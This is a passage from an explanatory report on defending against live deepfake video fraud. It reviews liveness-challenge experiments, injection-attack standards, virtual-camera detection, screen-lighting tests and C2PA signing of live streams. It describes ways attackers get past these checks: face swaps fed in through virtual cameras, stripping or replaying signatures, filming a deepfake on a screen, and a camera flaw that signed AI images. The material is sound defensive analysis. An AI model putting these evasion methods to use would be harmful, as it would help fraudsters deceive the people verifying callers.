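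Unpredictable requests work well against recordings. If a test picks four different actions, in random order, from a list of eight, there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible sequences. A fraudster with one recording therefore has about a 1 in 1,680 chance of having the right one. The clips that fooled the Arup employee would almost certainly have failed at the first request.

### Why a live face swap follows instructions

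A live face swap can pass the same test because it copies the impostor's movements. If a clerk asks "Marta" to turn left, the impostor turns, and Marta's face on the video turns too.

A good face swap can also fool software that checks movement, because the points that the software tracks all move correctly. For example, the validator that Firc and colleagues built at Brno marks 468 points on the face and 21 on each hand. It works out the head's rotation from the facial points and confirms that someone has covered their mouth by checking whether the hand overlaps it. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which checks on movement alone failed in commercial services and mobile apps.

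The gesture can still be useful because it may cause the swapping software to make a visible mistake. To catch the mistake, a verifier has to examine the picture during the gesture as well as confirm that the gesture took place.

### Provoking visible errors

Yisroel Mirsky, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, proposed a liveness test in *DF-Captcha* (2022), named after the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. When a call is suspicious, a recorded message asks the caller to do something that is easy for a person and hard for a deepfake program. The software cuts out the second or so that contains the response and compares it with clips of other people doing the same thing. It then shows the user the result and the clip, and the user can ask for another challenge.

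Mirsky's list of challenges includes folding an ear, poking a cheek, stroking hair, dropping an object and spilling water, and, for voice calls, whistling or humming a tune. Some of these actions require the software to simulate physics or hidden parts of the body. Others fall outside its training data, which might contain few pictures of the target with a hand over one eye. Mirsky expected the defender to keep the advantage, since adding a challenge is much easier than training a model to handle it.

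The evidence at that stage was limited. Mirsky animated a single photograph at 35 frames a second, tried some of the challenges and published screenshots of the face breaking down. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), which applied the idea mainly to voice calls, also reported early video trials. The fake showed negligible distortion as long as the face pointed straight at the camera.

Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022), in *GOTCHA*, tested the idea on a much larger scale at New York University. They filmed 47 people performing eight challenges, then used three deepfake programs to turn each person into each of the others. This produced about 56,000 clips, nearly all of them fake. Forty-three raters who had passed a test on spotting typical faults watched a sample and judged whether the person had completed the challenge and how fake the video looked. Their scores separated real clips from fakes with an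 AUC of 0.886.

Covering the face with a hand was the most effective challenge. Only 11% of the fakes made with DeepFaceLab, and 6% of those made with the program FSGAN, still showed the hand covering the face as required. Turning the head was much less revealing and was the weakest of the eight challenges by the researchers' automatic measure.

The challenges also made genuine videos look slightly worse. Raters' scores for visible faults rose by 25% for DeepFaceLab fakes and by 12% for genuine videos. Two published detectors did about as well as guessing on these clips, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.54, because the challenges provoked faults that their training data hardly contained. A model the researchers trained for the purpose reached 0.80.

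Mittal and colleagues then tried to defeat the challenges by retraining DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied footage and adding a component that separates the face from anything in front of it. The improved version handled several challenges, especially those that covered the face. When they used four challenges in a row, both the raters and the software gave the fakes fault scores close to 90%. The researchers acknowledged that a future program might pass all the challenges. At the time, the attack needed plenty of footage of the target, so it mostly threatened celebrities. FaceFusion now has a similar component and needs only a few photographs.

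A test also depends on the caller's cooperation. Mittal and colleagues asked 25 participants how willingly they would do each task to verify themselves in an online meeting. Participants were most willing to turn their head or cover their face with a hand, and least willing to stick out their tongue or shine a flash on their face. A bank can insist on a gesture, but an accounts clerk may hesitate to ask a chief executive to poke a cheek. Some honest callers can't perform certain gestures, and a virtual background may cut off part of a real hand. A legitimate caller using a Zoom avatar might also fail a request to cover the face.

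### The Brno experiment

Firc and colleagues tested whether challenges still expose face swaps made with programs that anyone can download. Six volunteers, three men and three women, each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 with a live face swap, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion with its mask turned on. The attacks impersonated 24 people, whom the researchers matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group because a mismatch tends to spoil a swap. The researchers fed the swapped video into the test through a virtual camera.

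In each session, volunteers sat still for two seconds, then the software asked them for five, six or nine actions in random order. They turned or leaned their heads, changed expression, covered an eye, the nose or the mouth, or combined two actions, such as covering the mouth while turning left. Meanwhile UCF, a published detector that had not been trained on either program's output, scored the picture.

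Pairing each of the 36 genuine sessions with each of the 72 attacks gives 2,592 pairs. While the volunteers sat still, the detector ranked about 316 of these pairs in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.878). When the researchers averaged its scores across all the gestures in each session, it ranked about 31 in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.988). The result barely changed when they used only the first five actions or left out any one volunteer.

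The gestures themselves probably account for only part of this improvement. No single type of gesture had an AUC above 0.943 (see table). Averaging over five or more actions cancels some of the detector's random errors, whereas the sitting-still test used a single two-second sample. The researchers did not ask anyone to sit still for as long as the gestures lasted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moving from the effect of recording for longer.

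| Requested action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions together | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face was the best challenge in the New York experiment, but it made FaceFusion's swaps harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. The likely reason is FaceFusion's mask, which lets the real hand hide part of the false face from the detector. The researchers did not repeat the test with the mask off, so they couldn't confirm this.

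It is also the only one of the eight comparisons with sitting still whose 95% uncertainty range excludes zero. If gestures made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the eight ranges would exclude zero by chance about a third of the time. The evidence for the apparent advantage of head turns is weaker still, since the range includes zero for both programs.

Impostors also took longer to respond. The median time from the end of one action to the start of the next was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower when they used a swap, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds. A test based only on the average response time in each session had an AUC of 0.732. Timing was most useful when volunteers had to cover their faces, where the AUC was 0.800, so it could partly make up for the detector's weakness on that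 action.

Much of the extra time may come from the swapping software and the virtual camera. An honest caller with an old laptop or a slow connection could therefore fail the test, and an impostor could respond sooner by using a faster graphics card. Firc and colleagues advise that anyone using a response-time test calibrate it on their own system.

The complete system combined two detectors' scores with a check that the person had finished every action in time. It accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Because these counts are small, the 95% range would run from about 0.3% to 10% for accepted attacks and from about 3% to 26% for rejected users, even if every session were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because each volunteer supplied 18 sessions.

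The volunteers also came from one broad ethnic group and sat 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera in diffuse daylight. The researchers discarded timed-out sessions without counting them, so the 11.1% excludes honest users who were too slow.

Even if the reported error rates are accurate, a bank with 100 impostors among 10,000 applicants would stop about 97 of them but also turn away about 1,100 honest people. The experiment gives good reason to combine a detector with several random actions and to give anyone who fails a further check.

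### What an ISO 30107-3 test covers

APCER and BPCER come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting how well a system detects presentation attacks. A laboratory shows the camera false faces, such as photographs, screens and masks, and measures the share the system accepts (APCER) and the share of genuine users it rejects (BPCER). The standard does not set a pass mark, so the value of a certificate depends on which fakes the laboratory tried and how many the system could accept and still pass.

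ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks, which replace the data after the sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains that the ISO series describes nine points where someone could attack a biometric system but deals only with false objects shown to the sensor. All 72 attacks in the Brno experiment were therefore outside the standard's scope, as the researchers acknowledge, although they reported their results using its error rates. A company can truthfully advertise a product as tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3 even if the product has no defence against a virtual camera.

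Good protection against presentation attacks may even encourage injection. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, said that the best liveness tests easily recognise a face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*).

CEN's specification distinguishes the "injection attack method", which is how false material enters the system, from the "injection attack instrument", which is the material itself, such as a deepfake video. The method might be a virtual camera or a "hook", a program that intercepts an app's instructions and changes what they do. A defence may stop one and miss the other because, for example, a check for virtual cameras doesn't examine the face, and a deepfake detector doesn't examine how the picture arrived.

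Testers rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it takes. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by the testing company iBeta, gives examples. Level 2 attacks in iBeta's tests typically use virtual cameras and emulators (programs that imitate a phone). At Level 3, testers alter an Android phone's operating system to replace the camera's output with false video. The live swaps that threaten most video calls need only the simpler Level 2 methods.

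An international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft, and its scope closely follows the European text, according to ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*. iBeta expects it to be published in 2027. A European standard for remote identity checks, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires tests against injection, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The latest American guidelines on digital identity also include requirements for detecting injection, as Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports. But these documents concern services that verify people's identities, such as a bank's sign-up process, so a company holding an ordinary meeting in Teams or Zoom can't rely on such tests.

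### Checking for a physical camera

One defence against injection is to check whether the video comes from a real camera. The simplest check reads the camera's name, but this fails if the attacker renames the camera. Researchers at the identity company Verigram collected 2,812 attack sessions for *Virtual camera detection*. In about three quarters of the sessions, the name did not reveal which virtual camera the attacker had used. Many attackers had chosen innocent names such as "front" or "back".

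The Verigram researchers examined the camera's behaviour instead. Their web app tries to set the camera's picture height to values from 11 to 10,001 pixels and its frame rate to values from 1 to 200 a second. For each attempt, it records what the browser reports, what the camera supplies and how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual one can change almost instantly. A virtual camera may also report a change it has not made.

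In one comparison on Linux, a physical camera took about 60 times as long as OBS Studio, a popular program for mixing video, to switch to a height of 240 pixels. OBS also stayed at 360 pixels when the requested height was 640, 1,001 or 3,001. But the physical camera responded to two of the six requests almost as quickly as OBS did. No single request reliably distinguishes the two, so the researchers trained a model on the whole set of responses.

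The model had an AUC above 0.9, but it would turn away many genuine users. With the threshold set to let through 10% of virtual cameras, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. That rose to 68.3% when the threshold let through 1% of virtual cameras, and to 91.7% at 0.1%. The researchers report that the same models did noticeably better with more training data. Their sample was also uneven, since most genuine users were on Android phones and only 9 of the 234 Linux sessions were genuine.

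The Verigram researchers recommend the lenient setting, followed by other tests to catch the attacks it misses. The added tests stop more attacks but also reject more genuine users. If users had to pass both this check and the Brno system, and the two made mistakes independently, about 0.3% of attacks would get through and about 24% of genuine users would be rejected.

Even a check that detected virtual cameras perfectly would reject honest people who use them, such as a teacher who appears beside slides in OBS. The Verigram researchers sorted sessions into genuine ones, virtual cameras showing prepared material and virtual cameras showing live face swaps, with no category for honest people using virtual cameras. Windows' composite camera is even harder to classify because it is a physical camera with Microsoft's effects added.

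A bank can ask customers to turn off their effects for the two minutes it takes to open an account. In a meeting, the same request would inconvenience many people and cause confusion that an attacker could use. Even so, companies are adding such checks to calls. InsiderPH's *Deepfake scams push firms to tighten identity verification* (2026) describes iProov Verified Meetings, a plug-in that analyses the picture for deepfakes and checks that the video comes from a physical camera. The host sees a red, amber or green status for the participant. The article gives no error rates and does not specify which colour an honest OBS user would get.

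A physical-camera check also misses some attacks. An impostor can point an ordinary webcam at a good screen showing the swap, which turns the injection back into a presentation attack. They could also play the false video from a second computer into a capture device, which many operating systems list as a USB camera. The check is only an inference from the camera's behaviour, and the Verigram researchers note that a skilled attacker could falsify the responses.

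### Lighting the face from the screen

A video caller usually faces a computer screen, a light source that the other side can influence. *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) uses this as a test. The software changes the light from the caller's display and measures in real time whether the caller's face changes as expected. The caller doesn't have to move, and a virtual camera playing old footage will not show the change.

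The effect can be measurable even when it is too small to see. Suppose room lighting gives a cheek a brightness of 100, and switching the screen from white to dark blue lowers it by 2. Random noise might shift each pixel by about 3, hiding the change in any one pixel. Averaging over 10,000 pixels cuts the noise a hundredfold, to 0.03, making the change easy to detect.

These conditions often fail on real calls. If sunlight makes the room ten times brighter, the camera lowers its exposure and the change shrinks to about 0.2, which compression may remove. The change also shrinks if the caller uses a phone with a small screen or sits far from the screen. The camera's automatic colour balance, Windows' relighting effect or Google Meet's lighting correction may correct the tint that the test measures. An honest caller in a bright office could therefore fail the test.

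A face swap could also pass, because the generator copies some of the lighting on the impostor's real face. Many programs also correct colour. Mittal and colleagues describe this step as sampling the impostor's skin colour around the swapped area and adjusting the false face to match, so an even tint from the screen would spread to the fake. Sudden or uneven light is harder to copy. Mittal and colleagues show a flash leaving a visible boundary on one fake face because the program's settings no longer suited the scene. Delay may also reveal a swap if the test measures timing closely enough.

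People are poor judges of these effects. In the New York experiment, a flash on the face led raters to mistake real clips for fakes and fakes for real ones, so software has to make the judgement, and the caller has to tolerate changes in the screen's light. The system in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* avoids special patterns by using whatever is already on the screen. A neural network learns to predict the screen's content from the light on a person's face, and a mismatch raises suspicion. Each person must first watch about 30 minutes of video in front of their webcam, so the method suits a regular team better than a first call from a stranger.

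*Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025) puts the signal in the room's lights instead of the caller's screen. Each lamp flickers in a faint pattern that looks like ordinary noise, and anyone who alters the video unwittingly disturbs this code. The code appears in every camera's footage, including recordings by strangers. This could help protect a press conference, where the organisers control the lighting, but it does little for a clerk who receives a call from an unknown room.

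### What a pass says about the caller

Passing an active liveness test is mainly evidence that someone is present, because they responded to a request they could not have predicted. It doesn't establish who they are. The North Korean whom KnowBe4 hired apparently showed a real face in four interviews and would have passed any fair gesture test. Identity checks also compare the face with a passport photograph, but a face swap is designed to match that photograph closely, so the result is only as reliable as the liveness test's ability to detect the swap.

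A pass also gives some support to fidelity if software has examined the face during several random actions or changes of light. That support covers only the face during the test, not the voice, the room or the rest of the call. An impostor could pass with their own face and then switch on a face swap. A physical-camera check supports part of the claim of origin because it suggests that a camera supplied the video, but it can't identify which camera. None of these tests shows integrity, because none can tell whether the data changed on the way.

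Gestures are becoming weaker evidence that a person is even present. If a fully generated avatar, such as those Wan-Streamer v0.2 produces, learns to cover one eye on request, a caller who obeys every instruction may be a program.

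## Signing live video at the source

Digital signatures can show whether someone changed the data on the way to the viewer, which detectors and liveness tests cannot do because they examine the picture. With a certificate, signatures are also evidence of where the video came from. C2PA's standard began with photographs and finished recordings, and C2PA (2026) added live video in version 2.3, released on 5 January. Broadcasters have started to try it. Video calls need a different method, which engineers were still presenting as a proposal in September 2026.

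### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest and uses "Content Credential" as the public name. A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a single statement about the media, such as which program created it or whether AI was involved (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). One assertion contains the hash of the picture and sound data, which ties the manifest to that particular file. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim. Altering an assertion causes a mismatch with the claim, and altering the claim invalidates the signature. C2PA (2025) chose to build this from existing standards, including the type of certificate that websites use.

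The signer can also state whether an assertion's content came from a source such as an ordinary operating system, a person who typed it in, or a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The signature is equally sound in each case, so a viewer needs this field to tell whether a location came from protected hardware or someone's keyboard, and the signer may not have filled it in.

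For a finished recording, the signer can use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each chunk of the video, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, and the signer signs only that one. In an hour-long recording cut into 1,800 two-second chunks, a player can check any chunk with just 11 other hashes. But the software can't calculate the final hash until it has the last chunk, and Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) points out that nobody can know in advance what a guest will say in a live interview.

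### Two ways to sign a stream

Broadcasters already cut live streams into segments of one to ten seconds, and version 2.3 signs these segments one at a time.

In the first method, every segment carries a complete manifest with its own signature. *Manifest Box Validation*, a guide to open-source checking software from the Streaming Video Technology Alliance, an industry group, explains that the segments are linked because each manifest contains its own identifier and the identifier of the manifest before it. If the manifest for segment 2 has the identifier "def-456" and the manifest for segment 3 lists a different identifier for the previous manifest, the chain is broken.

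The second method, Verifiable Segment Info, sends one manifest at the start, in the initialisation segment, a short file that the player loads before any video. The manifest lists the public halves of session keys, which are key pairs that the signer creates for the broadcast and can replace often. Each later segment carries only a small message, signed with a session key, that contains the segment's hash and sequence number. The player can verify the segment because its hash is signed with a session key, and the certificate holder signed the manifest that lists that key.

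The second method adds much less data. In *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party*, Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues (2026) reported that session keys added 0.56% to the size of a stream in their prototype, compared with about 5% for streams below 1.5 Mbit/s in earlier work that put a full manifest in every segment. For a two-second segment of a 1 Mbit/s stream, which contains 250,000 bytes, that is 1,400 bytes instead of 12,500.

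| | Full manifest in every segment | One manifest and session keys |
|---|---|---|
| What a segment carries | A complete manifest | A small signed message |
| How the player checks the order | Each manifest names the one before it | The segments have consecutive numbers |
| Extra data per two-second segment at 1 Mbit/s | About 12,500 bytes | About 1,400 bytes |
| Extra data per viewer per hour | 22.5 MB | 2.5 MB |
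| Can someone check a segment on its own? | Yes | Only with the manifest from the start |

Sending full manifests to a million viewers for an hour takes 22.5 terabytes, compared with 2.5 terabytes for session keys. The two percentages come from different experiments, so the ninefold difference is approximate. The difference also matters less for high-quality video, because manifest size doesn't grow much with picture quality. The same 12,500 bytes would add only 1% to a 5 Mbit/s stream. Viewers with slow connections are affected most, and Irdeto warns that too much extra data could force their players to switch to a worse picture. Full manifests make more sense where bandwidth is plentiful, or where a newsroom may later want to check one saved segment by itself.

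### What the player checks

With session keys, the player makes three checks on each segment. Suppose a forger wants to alter a live broadcast in which a minister says slowly, "We will not raise taxes", and the word "not" falls in segment 42.

A forger could generate a new segment 42 in which a deepfaked minister says "certainly", and sign it with their own key. The signature check catches this because the key isn't in the manifest. The forger could instead keep the genuine signed message and replace only the video. The signature then passes, but the hash in the message doesn't match the new video.

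The third option is to delete segment 42. The minister now appears to promise to raise taxes, but the signatures and hashes all pass because every remaining byte is genuine. The sequence numbers reveal the deletion because segment 43 arrives straight after 41. According to the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the software reports a gap, and it has separate codes for a segment that arrives twice or out of order. It stores the last 32 numbers, which cover about a minute of two-second segments.

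The software would presumably also report a gap if a viewer's connection dropped a segment. Haller describes a demonstration system by the video software company Qualabs in which a failed check doesn't stop playback. The player marks the problem and lets the viewer decide how to react, which seems right because a weak signal and a forger can produce the same code.

A forger could also replay a whole genuine broadcast from last month as if it were live. The signatures, hashes and sequence numbers would all be correct, and only the age of the session keys would reveal the replay. Each key has a creation time and a lifetime, and the alliance's software rejects expired keys. A replay an hour later could still succeed if the key lasts a day, so a broadcaster worried about replays needs short-lived keys. Full manifests have no session keys, so a player checking them would have to compare the signing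 time with the current time.

The simplest attack is to remove the signatures. The alliance's software returns no result for a segment without a signed message, and its sample program skips to the next one. The next signed segment reveals the gap if a forger removes the signature from only one. But if the forger strips the whole stream, including the manifest at the start, no check fails and the viewer sees an ordinary unsigned broadcast.

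### Why calls need something else

The live part of the C2PA standard covers only video packaged in the MP4 family of formats. *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), a session description from the IBC broadcasting trade show, explains that this excludes the unpackaged streams that WebRTC calls use. The sender also can't hash a two-second segment until it ends, which is far too long a delay for a conversation. Calls can continue when some packets are lost, but one missing packet changes a segment's hash.

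Shorter segments would reduce the delay but add more data to the stream. At 1 Mbit/s and 30 frames a second, an average frame is about 4,200 bytes, so attaching a 1,400-byte message to each frame would add a third to the stream. A signature alone can be as short as 64 bytes, or about 1.5% of a frame, so engineers could reduce the added data by making the message more compact.

A larger difference is who controls the signing key. A broadcaster wants its own server to sign honestly, and the attacker is someone else who alters or imitates the stream. On a fraudulent call, the attacker is the sender and owns the computer that would do the signing. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that this is hard to fix on a PC because the owner usually has administrator rights and can replace or modify any program, including the one that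 assembles manifests. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying a key, but it does little to stop another program from signing with it.

Software signing also can't establish that the picture came from a camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls this "garbage in, gospel out" because the program signs an injected false stream as it would any other. An impostor with a virtual camera could therefore send Marta's face with a valid signature. Phones are in a better position, according to Young and colleagues, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has broken the system's protections and can attest that a particular app is running unmodified.

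### Signatures inside the video stream

The common video compression formats, H.264, H.265 and H.266, let an encoder insert extra messages among the compressed pictures. These messages can carry signatures that don't depend on how the video is packaged. In *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level*, Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues describe three such messages, defined in the companion standard H.274 and together called Digitally Signed Content. The first marks the start of signed content and points to the signer's certificate, the second assigns pictures to groups, and the third carries the signature for each group.

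Each signature covers the hash of the current stretch of video and the hash of the one before, so nobody without the private key can remove, insert or reorder stretches unnoticed. A viewer who joins partway through doesn't have the previous hash, so they can't verify the first stretch they receive until the next signature arrives. They can then use that signature to verify both stretches.

On a call, a relay server often drops part of a stream, such as every second frame, to suit a participant with a slow connection. If the sender put those frames in a separate group, the remaining signatures would still verify. The sender can also put the same identifier in the signed video and the signed sound to show that they belong together. Without this, a forger could combine a genuine picture from one speech with genuine sound from another. To let broadcasters insert advertisements, the signer marks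 where the signed programme stops and restarts, and includes those marks in the signed data.

The player could also show each frame as it arrives and verify it a second or two later, when the signature comes. That would be too late to stop a viewer from seeing a forged frame, but it could still warn the target of a fraudulent call, who usually sends the money minutes afterwards. Lost packets would remain a problem.

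Security cameras use a similar approach. ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for networked cameras, has a media signing specification under which the camera places signatures in its compressed video. This suits surveillance footage because investigators may need to show months later that nobody has edited the recording, and the camera's owner is normally not the person under suspicion.

At IBC in September 2026, Andoni Morales Alastruey of the software company Fluendo proposed joining these signatures to C2PA. The method uses Digitally Signed Content to link C2PA manifests into the compressed video, so that they survive a change of packaging or transport. An accompanying open-source demonstration encodes a live source in H.265, sends it to a streaming server over WebRTC and has a client verify it on arrival. The demonstration is a broadcast with a very short delay. A two-way call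 would need the same functions in every participant's app, and certificates for ordinary people's devices.

### Who signs today

Signing at the source began with cameras. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In 2024, YouTube began to label some uploads "captured with a camera." The label required that every tool used support C2PA and that no edit break the chain of provenance, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). Google brought signed photographs to a mass market with the Pixel 10 phone in 2025, and Sony launched the first professional C2PA video camera for journalists that September.

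Live signing is newer. *Ensuring Video Authenticity with C2PA on AWS* describes how the Canadian broadcaster CBC worked with Amazon's cloud division on signing segmented video. In April 2026, the German public broadcaster WDR took part in a demonstration at a trade show in Las Vegas. *Verifiable Authenticity for Streaming Video* (2026), from the Dutch software company Unified Streaming, calls it the first complete chain from signing to playback for live and on-demand streams. The player checked each segment as it played and showed that WDR had produced the programme and Unified Streaming had signed it. Unified Streaming launched the system as a product in August (Unified Streaming, 2026).

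In this system, signing at the source means signing at the broadcaster's server. Unified Streaming's software signs the video in the last stage of preparation before it goes to the delivery network, so the signature doesn't cover the path from the camera through the mixing desk. If someone slipped a false feed into the control room, the server would sign it. The live encoder Norsk also "signs whatever it's given" by default, according to its manual. Users can choose a stricter setting that checks the incoming video for a verified signature and sends a notification when there is none, but the encoder still signs the segment.

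Smaller services also sign live video. Streamplace, a decentralised streaming service, signs every one-second segment with the streamer's own key and does not use certificate authorities. Viewers look up the key through the streamer's online identifier.

C2PA launched a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 and keeps a public list of the products that have passed. The programme covers products that sign, products that check signatures and the authorities that issue certificates. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. When it announced version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). Most use of the standard therefore takes place in products that C2PA has not assessed, and their makers can only assert that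 they follow it.

### Valid, trusted and true

A "valid" credential is intact, while a "trusted" one also comes from a signer on C2PA's trust list. Anyone can create a certificate, type "WDR" in the name field and use it to sign a forged broadcast with correct hashes and consecutive numbers. The forgery's credential would be valid but not trusted, so a player that shows a green tick for "valid" would mislead its viewers.

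*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which a forger strips the manifest from genuine material and attaches a new one with different assertions. The paper stresses that a valid signature shows which key signed the statements, not whether they are true.

Whether a place on the trust list deserves trust is disputed. C2PA describes conformance as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that certification relied largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examined the products' source code. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, reply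 in effect that the programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. The two accounts are partly compatible, since those levels concern products that sign, while the critics also object that products that check signatures have no security requirements.

Golaszewski and colleagues tested the checking tools and found that approved ones sometimes gave contradictory results for the same picture. They also found ways to change what viewers see without breaking the signature. An independent timestamp shows when someone signed a file, but nothing in the signed data refers to it, so an attacker can replace it with another. This matters for any video whose meaning depends on its date, such as footage of a riot. The standard also lets signers leave some data out of the hash, for example so that a photographer can later remove a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro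 left the location out of the hash, and the researchers inserted a false one that an approved tool displayed.

In its specification, C2PA tells signers to choose these exclusions so that nothing an attacker puts there can materially affect how people interpret the file. A false location clearly can affect how people interpret a picture of a war zone. Golaszewski and colleagues write that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

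### A signed camera in front of a screen

A forger can get a genuine signature without breaking any cryptography by playing a deepfake on a good monitor and filming it with a signing camera. The camera accurately records the light from the screen and signs the result with its own key. The hash matches, the sequence is complete, the maker is on the trust list, and the assertion that a camera captured the picture is correct. Integrity and origin hold, but fidelity fails because the camera recorded a deepfake instead of a real event.

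Stronger hardware doesn't stop this attack, because the picture is already false when it reaches the lens. Even the design in *Signing Right Away*, which encrypts the data on its way from the sensor to a trusted execution environment, protects against a different attack, in which false video is injected along that path.

Measuring depth helps more. On a face half a metre from the camera, the tip of the nose is roughly ten centimetres closer than the ears, whereas a monitor is flat. C2PA's specification has an assertion for a depth map and a code that a signer can attach when the map doesn't match the scene, with a "picture-of-picture attack" as the example. The depth map is optional, so a camera without a depth sensor can still produce a trusted credential. A forger could also fool a depth sensor by projecting a face onto a head-shaped dummy or wearing a mask.

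Pointing a signing camera at a screen is less of a threat to broadcasters, because their staff know what the camera is filming and would have to deceive their own newsroom. It is a serious weakness in any plan to use signing cameras to authenticate strangers on calls. Combining signatures with liveness tests would help, because a signature shows that a physical camera produced the stream, and a liveness test looks for a screen in front of that camera.

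### Stolen and misused keys

A flaw in a camera's software can let it sign content it did not capture, as Nikon learned in 2025. The Z6III became the first Nikon camera to support C2PA through a firmware update in late August. Within about a week, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several raw images and sign the result, even when one of them came from a camera without C2PA. A photographer known as Horshack had found the flaw and used it to get the camera to sign a photo of a screenshot.

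Horshack then wrote software that converts any digital picture into Nikon's raw format, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The camera could now sign an exact copy of an AI-generated image, with no screen involved. The key never left the camera, which used it to sign a picture that its sensor had not recorded.

Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that this only stopped more owners from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would delete the certificate. Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

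Revocation works only if the viewer's software checks for it. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because querying the issuer about a certificate may reveal what the user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that tools could avoid this by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, but the specification forbids doing so. They date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. When they tested a signed AI image after that, Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

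Session keys limit this kind of damage in live video. A stolen key can sign false segments only until it expires, and the broadcaster can issue a new manifest with fresh keys in the middle of a programme. But a thief who takes the key behind the certificate can approve their own session keys, and stopping them again depends on revocation. Small streamers are likely to be the most exposed. In the conference talk *decentralized public broadcast with streamplace*, the speaker explained that streamers using OBS paste their long-lived private key into the program's stream-key field, and called the mechanism "slightly primitive". Anyone who copies the key from that field can sign as the streamer.

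Verification can also fail because a legitimate certificate has expired. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. This hardly matters to a live viewer, but a court examining a recording of the broadcast may find that it no longer verifies.

### When there is no credential

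Most video reaches viewers without a credential, usually for innocent reasons. The camera or encoder may not support signing, or a platform may have removed the credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the steps that strip credentials, and it treats a manifest as evidence of provenance but a missing manifest as no evidence either way.

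A missing credential is stronger evidence that a video is fake when more genuine video arrives with one. Suppose 10,000 streams claim to come from a broadcaster, 100 of them are fake, and no fake has a trusted credential. If 1% of the genuine streams arrive with credentials, 9,801 arrive without them, and a stream without a credential has a 1.0% chance of being fake, about the same as before the check. If 95% arrive with credentials, the chance rises to 17%. At 99.9%, only about 10 genuine streams lack a credential, and the chance is 91%.

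A missing credential is therefore a strong warning only when the viewer knows that the source always signs its video and that the signatures arrive intact. WDR could meet both conditions on its own website and app, where it controls the player, but this would be much harder on social media. Video calls from ordinary laptops usually aren't signed, so the lack of a credential is no reason to suspect Marta.

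Young and colleagues worry that as credentials become common enough for people to expect them, viewers may dismiss genuine footage without one, such as a bystander's video of human rights abuses from a cheap phone. They call on the industry to research and agree on how tools should display provenance, and to promote media literacy. They also recommend an invisible watermark that refers to a stored copy of the manifest, so that a tool can still find the record if someone strips the manifest from the media. They worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (approximate hashes that match similar pictures). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required the media's exact hash to match the one in the manifest. Live streams often fail that requirement once a platform re-encodes them.

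## Keeping a signed stream verifiable after AI processing

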